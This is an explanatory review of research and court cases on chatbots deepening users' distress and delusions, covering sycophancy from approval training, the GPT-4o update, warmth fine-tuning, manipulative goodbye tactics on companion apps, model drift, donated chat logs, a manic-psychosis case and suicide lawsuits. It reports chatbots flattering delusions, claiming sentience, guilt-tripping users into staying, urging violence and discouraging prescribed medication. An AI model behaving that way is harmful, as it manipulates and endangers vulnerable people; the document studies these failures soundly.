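They also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 with help from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Among people who received random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it. Among those who used the default chatbot, 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% among people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The default chatbot also raised confidence about as much as the confirming one. A number puzzle involves none of the fear or loneliness of a real crisis, but the experiment does provide evidence from people that agreeable help can leave them both wrong and confident.

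*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) contains the closest published equivalent to the loop gain. It multiplies how strongly the chatbot echoes a belief by how much the user likes being flattered. If the product is below a threshold set by the user's tendency to doubt, a user with no initial leaning returns to uncertainty. Above the threshold, uncertainty becomes unstable and the user moves towards one of two confident positions, one of them delusional. With the paper's symmetric settings and a product of twice the threshold, the belief the user settles on works out at about 90% certainty.

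Belief in this model settles at a new level, whereas mood in the spiralling conversation runs to the end of the scale. Belief then resists small pushes back, but Ghosh and colleagues find that strong enough outside evidence can still reverse it. Their model, too, is purely mathematical, and nobody has measured a real user's threshold.

### Why feelings behave differently

These models of belief don't transfer directly to distress. In Bayesian reasoning, a user who accepted ten reports yesterday gives them the same weight today, so even a slight bias in the replies can accumulate. A mood usually fades unless something sustains it, which is why p is below 1 in all three conversations above. Other things being equal, a spiral of feeling should therefore need a stronger push in each round than a spiral of belief.

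Good evidence can correct a false belief, but a bereaved person's grief is not an error, and even an accurate reply may deepen it. Chandra and colleagues say their model covers only belief, and they suggest extending it to co-rumination between friends.

Each kind of spiral can make the other worse. If the lonely man comes to believe "I am invisible", that belief will lower his mood every evening, which the minimal model would represent as a more negative *a*. His low mood then makes the belief seem more plausible.

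Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that theories focused on belief miss a more basic change they call "existential drift", in which a person's sense of what is real and shared with others gradually shifts. A chatbot seems like another person confirming what the user takes to be real, but it has no independent view of the world. Someone could drift in this way without holding any belief a psychiatrist would call delusional, and neither the Bayesian models nor a mood scale would detect it.

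### Does the loop begin with the illness?

A serious objection to all of this is that the illness may come first. Karthik Sarma, a doctor training in psychiatry at the University of California, San Francisco, calls it a "chicken and egg" problem in a UCSF article (2026). One of his patients showers a lot when becoming manic, and the showers are a symptom of the mania, not its cause. Heavy chatbot use could likewise be a symptom. It could also trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make an illness that was already coming start sooner or be more severe.

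Nielsen and Osler favour the view that chatbots aggravate existing problems. They argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in otherwise healthy people, clinics would be seeing far more cases, because so many people use chatbots. This is a good argument against a large effect on healthy people, but it doesn't rule out a rare one. Nielsen and Osler also suggest that vulnerable people may seek out more intense conversations.

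The published cases fit this view but don't prove it. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviewed 35 sources and found that psychiatric history, substance use, lost sleep and prolonged chatbot use came up repeatedly. The loop it proposes starts with vulnerability. But its list of "cases" mixes patient reports with surveys and opinion articles, so it can't show how often vulnerability came first.

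Dohnány and colleagues, three of whom work at Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, concede much of the objection. They say that causality is hard to infer from anecdotal reports, many parts of their proposal are speculative, and nobody knows how common the loop is. They expect the greatest risk among people who are already vulnerable, and subtler effects in everyone else. They also speculate that the unusual language of psychosis or mania could push a chatbot into behaviour its developers never tested. Their framework therefore allows for an illness to start the loop and for the chatbot to make it worse.

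Nielsen and Osler also object to the label *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, because a chatbot has no mind to be deluded. Dohnány and colleagues already concede this point, and use "belief" for a chatbot only as shorthand for its ability to play a character who has beliefs.

To claim that the chatbot merely reflects an illness is to set q to zero in the minimal model, so that replies have no influence on the user. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this claim on real chats in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated logs containing 390,447 messages, and a language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the data far better than one in which the chatbot could echo the user but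 not affect them.

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next message, but that effect halved within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's effect on itself was the largest. Its earlier delusional messages raised the odds of another one about threefold, compared with about one and a half times for its effect on the user. This self-influence is the carry-over, s, that the simplest version of the minimal model leaves out, though here it concerns delusional content, not mood.

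These results make it harder to argue that chatbots only echo their users, but they don't establish cause. Something the logs don't record, such as several nights without sleep, could make both sides' messages more delusional, one after the other. The labels describe what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it or how distressed they were. The donors had come forward because of harm, so their chats can't show what happens to most users. An experiment that varied the chatbot's replies would provide stronger evidence, but Mehta and colleagues rule it out because deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical.

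## Which design features push a conversation towards escalation?

Most of the evidence about design features comes from experiments on chatbots, because experimenting on their users is much harder. Researchers can retrain a model, change its instructions or edit its side of a conversation, and then measure how its replies change without putting anyone at risk. These experiments can show that a feature makes replies more agreeable or more emotional, but usually not how those replies would affect a distressed person.

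In the minimal model, a company's choices can change all three parameters for the chatbot's tone (r, b and s). They can also make each reply matter more to the user (q), for instance by presenting the chatbot as a friend, and affect how many rounds the conversation lasts.

### Training on approval

Companies have a good reason to train chatbots on people's ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to rate agreement highly.

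Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this preference turns into behaviour. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on ratings.) The developer first builds a reward model, which learns from raters' choices between pairs of replies and gives any new reply a score. Further training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the probability of each reply changes like this:

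new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly training favors higher-scoring replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. If agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections, training at β = 1 raises agreement to about 54%, and training at β = 2 raises it to about 76%. A model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 7% at β = 2, so a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before training is partly protected.

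Training that optimises weakly for reward makes a model agree with users more if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can have the same effect, even if corrections score higher on average. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

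Their main result holds for any trait of a reply, so it would apply to emotional intensity too if raters rewarded it. Training on feedback from the mostly indifferent readers in Chi and colleagues' study would do little to amplify intensity, but a furious user who gives a thumbs-up to a furious reply is rewarding it.

Approval may not be the main source of sycophancy, though. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. After fine-tuning, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

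The benchmark closest to emotional support checks whether replies validate the user, avoid direct guidance and accept the user's premise. Fine-tuning raised the three models' scores on it from 41–53% to 75–84%. Some of that increase reflects ordinary kindness, because comforting a grieving person counts as validation. Yang and colleagues also found that the training datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy inside each model were all fine-tuning datasets.

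If commercial models are similar, the developer's choice of training examples deserves more of the blame than users' taste for flattery. But the models studied have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ratings from millions of users may have a stronger effect than the preference data in an open training recipe.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained on live ratings. It released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", which is close to a description of affective escalation.

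OpenAI uses several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company believes that this signal, combined with changes to memory and the use of fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

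The update did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to go ahead. It was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the process either. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that training had started to reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at earning approval.

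By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account is probably the best evidence that a change in training can push a mass-market chatbot towards escalation, and the company had little reason to exaggerate the problem. But the account doesn't give figures for how much the replies changed or describe what happened to users who were distressed that weekend. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. Several changes went out together, so how much of the shift in replies came from thumbs-up clicks is still a guess.

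### Warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied warmth, a quality many companies deliberately seek. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be more empathetic, validating and informal, while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

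The researchers tested each model before and after warmth training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When users said they were sad as they asked the question, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

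Warm models were also more likely to accept a false belief stated in the question, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." When a question included both a false belief and an emotional remark, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher when it included neither.

To check whether retraining itself was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Using a system prompt to ask a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

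The experiment measured wrong answers, so it did not cover questions like "Did they leave me out on purpose?", which have no answer key. But a chatbot that agrees more readily with someone because they are sad is a serious concern, given the spirals of belief described earlier. Ibrahim and colleagues also report early signs that warm models affirm people too readily when giving personal advice.

In a later study, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is to blame. They rebuilt the training set with almost ten times as many conversations and added a control they considered missing, a set of models trained on the original ChatGPT replies with no change of tone. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the neutral training did about as much damage as the warm training, and sometimes more. One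 model's score for honesty under pressure fell from 0.50 to 0.42 after warm training and to 0.34 after neutral training. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the mismatch between long ChatGPT conversations and short test questions.

Both results could be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on much larger models, which seemed to lose little from retraining. Only the smallest model in their study lost general knowledge, and it was about the size that Shi and colleagues used. Small models may get worse after almost any retraining, which would hide the effect of warmth. Running the neutral control on large models would help settle the question.

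The two studies also differ on emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions. In all six model versions they tested, these remarks made the model slightly less likely to echo the user's opinion. The models still echoed it about nine times out of ten, so there was little room for them to get worse. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six versions. One unmodified model's accuracy dropped from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes suggested crisis support instead of answering emotional medical questions.

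Warmth has benefits. In the same study, warm training raised one model's score for counselling replies from 3.47 to 4.28 and another's from 3.55 to 4.49, as judged by GPT-4o. A chatbot can also be warm about feelings and direct about facts. Telling GPT-4o-mini to do this gave the best general-knowledge score of any prompt, whereas telling it to be warm throughout lowered its score from 0.732 to 0.620. None of the prompts reduced sycophancy much. Even with the best one, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user's stated opinion 89% of the time.

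### Characters and declared feelings

On companion apps, the chatbot often plays a character, and many people enjoy this. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 discussions from the Reddit forum for Character.AI, where users can create characters and publish them for others. People came for social contact and to enter fictional worlds they loved, among other reasons. The paper describes the app as a "socio-emotional sandbox" in which people can try out roles and express emotions. Users reported becoming attached to characters and feeling embarrassed about it.

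Some creators design their characters to be hostile or distant, and a character that weeps or rages may be doing exactly what the user wanted. The danger is that the chatbot stays in character after the user has stopped treating the conversation as role-play.

There is some evidence that companion chatbots handle crises badly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites an earlier study in which a small percentage of users disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or potentially harmful replies. But a bad reply doesn't show that role-play was the cause. When the chatbot in Chu and colleagues' example answered a suicidal message with "Goodbye", it may have been continuing a scene, or the model may have failed to detect that the message was suicidal. The claim that a chatbot kept up a role after a user was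 obviously in danger is an allegation made in lawsuits.

Declarations of love or sentience could increase the effect of each reply on the user (q). Many users form strong attachments. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described reactions similar to grief. A company can therefore also cause distress by abruptly making a character colder.

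None of this shows that the chatbot's declarations created the attachment. People who want a romance are more likely to download Replika, and the app has other features that encourage closeness. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) lists human-like avatars, customisable personalities and adaptation to the user's preferences, and notes that such apps may also provide cheap and accessible support for lonely people.

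The close-friend persona that Chi and colleagues tested did not reliably amplify users' emotions, but it was much milder than the jealous-lover personas on role-play apps. All of these studies used text, so they can't show what a sympathetic or tearful voice would add.

### Hooks at goodbye

The easiest way to stop the escalation is to stop chatting. De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave.

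The researchers first audited six popular apps. GPT-4o simulated a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and checked each reply to the goodbye for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing.

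The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the chatbot would suffer if left alone, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 US adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The software picked the chatbot's reply at random, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

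| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

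All five tactics made people stay longer and write more. People who received the hint of one more thing stayed out of curiosity, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages under every tactic. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. About three quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

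The plea closest to a declaration of love was the least effective. About a fifth of the people who replied to it objected, which suggests that a chatbot can put people off by saying it needs them when they have known it for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react differently.

These hooks affect escalation mainly by prolonging the conversation. Three or four extra messages would benefit the user in the steadying conversation but could do a great deal of harm to the user in the spiralling one. The hooks can also provoke new anger. A third of those who wrote back after the role-played restraint reacted negatively, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

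The experiment provides limited evidence about distress because its participants were paid and were not selected for being upset, and even the most effective version of the tactic kept them for less than two minutes on average. The tactic also depends on the user saying goodbye, which happened in only 12% to 23% of conversations from three other chatbots, although the share rose above half among the most engaged users.

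De Freitas and colleagues point out that most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so the companies benefit when people stay. The companies therefore have a motive to use these tactics, but the audit can't show that anyone programmed them. On three of the apps, including the two with the highest rates, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and the way users had written those characters may explain some of the pleading. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can work without such tactics.

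Delaying a goodbye can occasionally be right. If someone has just mentioned suicide and then says goodbye, a chatbot should probably ask whether they are safe before the conversation ends.

### Dark histories and the model's own drift

Memory lets a chatbot continue from the last conversation, so users don't have to explain their lives again each time. But chatbots tend to produce text that fits what came before, so if earlier conversations were full of despair, the replies will often be despairing too.

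*Gemma Needs Help* tests this tendency using a model's expressed frustration. The researchers took extremely frustrated replies, cut off the last 200 tokens (fragments of words), paraphrased what remained and had several models continue from there. No model consistently recovered. Even a version the researchers had trained to stay calm produced highly frustrated continuations 38% of the time.

The format of the history made little difference. When the researchers pasted the whole conversation into a single message as plain text, 77% of replies to impossible puzzles were highly frustrated by the eighth turn, similar to the results in a normal chat. Products with memory also give the model text from earlier conversations, so a dark summary from last week could plausibly have some of the same effect as a dark conversation today.

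This is only indirect evidence about memory in real products. OpenAI says memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. A calm history should also help keep a conversation calm, as neutral prompts did in the puzzle experiments.

Models differ greatly in how far they drift towards negative emotion. With repeated rejection, more than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma, an open Google model, contained strong negative emotion. The figure was below 1% for the models from outside Google, including versions of Claude, GPT and Grok. Google's Gemini models also showed the problem, but less severely.

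The difference seems to come from the training that teaches a model to act as an assistant. Before that training, Gemma and two rival models expressed similar amounts of frustration when continuing the same text. The training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. A company can therefore create this kind of instability without intending to, and its competitors can avoid it.

The researchers also found a remedy that needed little training data. They built 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, each with a calm reply and a frustrated one, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, including those without puzzles, and Gemma did just as well on mathematics and reasoning as before. Training Gemma to imitate calm replies did not work, and telling it to stay calm helped only partly.

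The remedy makes a spiral much less likely to start, but it doesn't reliably end one that has already started. The researchers also worried that it might only hide the problem. Their measurements suggested that the negative emotion had weakened in the model's internal activity too, but they would still prefer developers to prevent the instability during the original training.

All of these experiments relied on rejection. A lonely person who writes sadly but never criticises the chatbot might not trigger this drift, though someone who keeps writing "you don't understand" might, because that is also a rejection. The percentages therefore don't show how often chatbots drift with distressed users.

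Developers train models to play a helpful assistant by default, and in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, identify a pattern of internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to that role. Models often drifted out of it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own workings. This drift predicted harmful or bizarre replies, and keeping the internal activity within a fixed range made the models more stable. A chatbot could therefore become less reliable when users are distressed and most need it to be steady.

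Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts such as "loving" and "angry". When a user writes that everything is terrible, the "loving" representation becomes active before and during the reply. Claude's sympathy in that example seems to involve more than copying the user's sadness, although the model may also represent that sadness.

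Strengthening the representations of positive emotions also changed what the model preferred, so these representations affect its behaviour. This suggests that developers may one day be able to detect a shift towards despair inside a model before it appears in the replies, though it doesn't show that Claude feels anything.

### Which features have the strongest evidence?

Plaintiffs describe several of these features as design defects, so it matters which claims have experimental support. The table ranks the features from strongest to weakest evidence that they push conversations towards escalation.

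| Feature | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks at goodbye | De Freitas and colleagues' randomised experiment with 1,161 people, and their audit of six apps | Shows longer chats, not deeper distress |
| Dark history and drift within a conversation | Experiments in *Gemma Needs Help*; donated chat logs in Mehta and colleagues' study | Measures a model's frustration and delusional content, not a user's mood |
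| Training for warmth | Ibrahim and colleagues' tests on five models | Measures wrong answers; Shi and colleagues found similar damage from neutral training in small models |
| Training on approval | OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update; Shapira and colleagues' theory and experiments | OpenAI made several changes at once; Yang and colleagues found most sycophancy in place before preference training |
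| Friend persona | Chi and colleagues' comparison of first replies | More agreement, but no reliable change in amplification |
| Memory between sessions | OpenAI's remark about some cases | No measured effect on distress |
| Role-play that continues through a crisis | Allegation only | Poor crisis replies have other possible causes |
| Declared love or sentience that deepens a crisis | Allegation only | Attachment may come first |

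## What happened in conversations that ended in serious harm?

Few people outside the chatbot companies can read the long conversations of users who came to serious harm. The largest published collection comes from 19 people who gave their chat logs to researchers. Doctors have also published a few cases, and families have filed lawsuits that quote chatbot replies chosen by their lawyers.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

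*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the same 19 people whose logs Mehta and colleagues used to estimate who influenced whom. Some had answered a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people with similar experiences, and journalists had already written about several of them. Most of the chats whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and others lost weeks to delusions that damaged their careers and relationships.

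The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each marking whether a message has a particular feature, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then applied the codes to every message, using the previous three messages as context. On a test sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another (kappa 0.57 and 0.61).

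In the average log, 65% of the chatbot's messages affirmed or encouraged the user, and 37.5% attached grand significance to the user or their ideas. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21% of its messages, and it did so at least five times in 18 of the 19 logs. It expressed romantic interest in 9% of its messages in the average log, but in more than a fifth of all its messages pooled across the logs, because romance was more common in the longest ones.

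Affection tended to come from both sides. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The usual rate is an average over all 19 people, so part of the increase may reflect that some users were in a romance throughout and others never were.

Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at the same relative point. They continued more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking. But the regression doesn't compare each person with themselves, so a few devoted users with long, loving chats could produce the whole result, and the data fit that explanation equally well. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment,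 a declaration of devotion was the least effective way to keep users talking when they had just met the chatbot.

### How the chatbots answered talk of suicide and violence

Two of the researchers checked by hand every user message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages with suicidal thoughts and 82 with violent ones.

| The chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
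|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings behind them | 66% | 60% |
| Discouraged harm or pointed to help | 56% | 17% |
| Encouraged or enabled harm | 10% | 33% |

Clinicians also acknowledge the pain behind such thoughts, so the behavior in the first row isn't a failing in itself. The last row is alarming, but its figures are unreliable. The paper's results section gives 17%, not 33%, for encouragement of violence. The 17% may be a mistake, because the paper also gives 16.7% for replies that discouraged violence.

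A larger problem is that the researchers hand-checked all the users' messages in this analysis but only a sample of the chatbot's. Human raters reviewed ten replies that the model had flagged as enabling self-harm and ten it had flagged as enabling violence. In each set, a majority of raters agreed with the flag on only three replies. One of the disputed replies was a mystical passage about resurrection. The true rates of encouragement could therefore be well below those in the table.

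The figures also describe very few people. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so one long conversation could greatly change any of these percentages.

Some individual replies are bad by any standard. One user, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff or die trying. The chatbot's reply was just as heated and gave him a next step, suggesting that he first try to bring her back. It added that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do it with her beside him as "retribution incarnate".

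### What the logs can and can't show

Most of the 19 stories are about belief more than distress. The researchers' summaries of the logs list pseudoscientific theories as a theme in nine and AI sentience in nine, but emotional distress in only three. Through talking about physics, one man came to think he had invented a way to see the future, and the chatbot flattered him when he decided to notify space agencies. He may well have been happy at the time. The study can't show whether distress and emotional language intensified each other, because none of its 28 codes rates how upset a user was.

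One user's conversation shifted from screenwriting to romance. The user had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love with it after it produced love letters. Once a chatbot had taken up a delusional theme, its own earlier statements helped to sustain it. Mehta and colleagues estimate that in about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier delusional statements had raised the odds of another one at least sevenfold. Users' own earlier statements had an effect that large in under 3% of their messages.

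The sample can't show how common any of this is. The donors came forward because they felt harmed, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion, so delusions turn up in all 19 because of how the sample was selected. The chatbot affirmed the user in 65% of its messages, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether that is unusual. People who chat with GPT-4o for months and come to no harm might receive just as much affirmation. Moore and colleagues also had no medical records to compare with the logs.

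### A manic episode, with the chatbot's replies

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties for whom both medical records and a transcript are available. He had no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and over the following week he became euphoric, talked fast and slept about five hours in six nights. He also spent long periods talking to GPT-4o. He believed that his brain had been perfected, but his partner and a friend thought something was badly wrong and brought him to a London emergency department.

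The transcript runs from shortly after the user's drug use until he was in the emergency department. He began by asking about magic mushrooms, and the chatbot emphasised their promise and only briefly cautioned him about the risks. Its replies became more grandiose as he did. When he asked whether he had "completed life", the chatbot told him he had finished "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether his clarity compared to an AI's, it answered that together they were "borderline cosmic".

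He kept expressing some doubt, asking whether his experiences were real, what mania was, and why he was in hospital. When he asked about mania, the chatbot replied, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It treated his doubt as evidence that he was well, saying that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. While he was in hospital, it told him that his state was too vast for most people to hold and that "systems react instead of understand". When he asked whether its answers were correct, it assured him they were.

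Some of the chatbot's advice was sensible. It told him to get enough sleep, not to quit his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and cited the chatbot's advice. His refusal is the most concrete harm in the report, because both he and the doctors connected it to a particular piece of advice.

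Shah and Morrin think the drugs probably brought on the illness, and they call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Lack of sleep, gambling debts, stress at work and a parent's death a few years earlier could also have contributed. His recovery doesn't show how much, if at all, the chatbot contributed. He improved over two weeks on the ward, where his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT", but he also slept, took olanzapine and saw a psychologist during that time.

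The patient's account supports the smaller claim that the chatbot made a bad episode worse. He had used AI at work and at home for years and trusted it. He says he became attached as the conversation went on, and began to ignore his family, friends and doctors. He later gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he see a doctor. This isn't quite a fair test, because the second model was responding without days of prior mystical conversation.

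In terms of the minimal model, this looks like an upward loop. The man's elation and the elation the chatbot expressed rose together, with no sadness on either side, and his belief that he was awakening grew with them.

### Four cases that reached court

In each of the four cases below, relatives or an estate blame a company for a death. Their claims about the chatbot's role are allegations, except where an exchange from the chat logs is public.

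Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking on Character.AI to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died in February 2024. His mother alleges in her complaint that he had fallen in love with the character and withdrawn from the rest of his life. In one published exchange, he told the chatbot that he thought about killing himself. Staying in character, it angrily told him not to talk like that and said it would die if it lost him. He answered that perhaps they could die together. In their last exchange, he promised to come home to the character, and it pleaded with him to do so. Character.AI disputes part of the record, saying that he had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit, which the app allowed, but that claim doesn't concern the exchanges about suicide. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed, according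 to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. Courthouse News reports that he started using ChatGPT for homework and that, according to his parents, it became his "suicide coach" over several months. They allege that it affirmed his feeling that life was meaningless. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that when he was anxious, ChatGPT told him many people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch", and that it drew him away from his family. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and that after he attempted suicide in March, it advised him on hiding the signs. OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company says that he had suicidal thoughts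 for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83, and then himself. They lived together in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). In chats shown in videos Soelberg had posted, the chatbot tells him that he isn't mentally ill and supports his suspicion that people are conspiring against him. The estate also alleges that the chatbot agreed when he said his mother had tried to poison him. The public chats contain no discussion of killing her, and he had years of mental health trouble before he used ChatGPT, according to press accounts. When the estate sued, OpenAI called the case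 heartbreaking but didn't address the merits.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts his family's lawsuit among 13 complaints that OpenAI faced within two days that October. His lawyers describe a healthy boy, top of his class, with no history of mental health problems. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the firms, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations over about three months and convinced him that living meant suffering and that dying would set him free. The firm adds that police investigated his death and could not trace it to trouble at home or in his emotional life. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), that the words "eudaimonia", an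 ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The family also says ChatGPT knew he was a minor and failed to intervene, according to the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI in *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*.

### Which cases show escalation?

| Case | Where the chatbot's words come from | Emotion rising on both sides | Reinforced belief | Failure to act on danger |
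|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer | Published excerpts; complaint | Visible in one exchange | Little sign | Alleged |
| Raine | Quotations and counts in the complaint | Alleged for him; the quoted replies are mostly soothing | Alleged (hopelessness) | Alleged, with OpenAI's own flags as support |
| Soelberg and Adams | His videos; complaint | Unclear | Visible in the videos | Alleged |
| Habib | Lawyers' and father's accounts | No sign | Alleged | Alleged |
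| The patient with mania | Transcript | Visible, but elation | Visible | Visible; it advised against medication |

Setzer's case comes closest to affective escalation. He disclosed a suicidal thought, the chatbot responded with more emotion than he had shown, and he turned its words about dying into a shared plan. The chatbot's outburst discouraged suicide, so a simple check for encouragement of suicide would probably have passed it. But in that reply the chatbot did not step out of the story, for example by telling him that it was a computer program and that he should talk to a parent that night. The final exchange is harder to interpret. A person who knew about the earlier messages might have heard a threat in "home", but the model may have been continuing a love scene with the obvious next line for a reunion.

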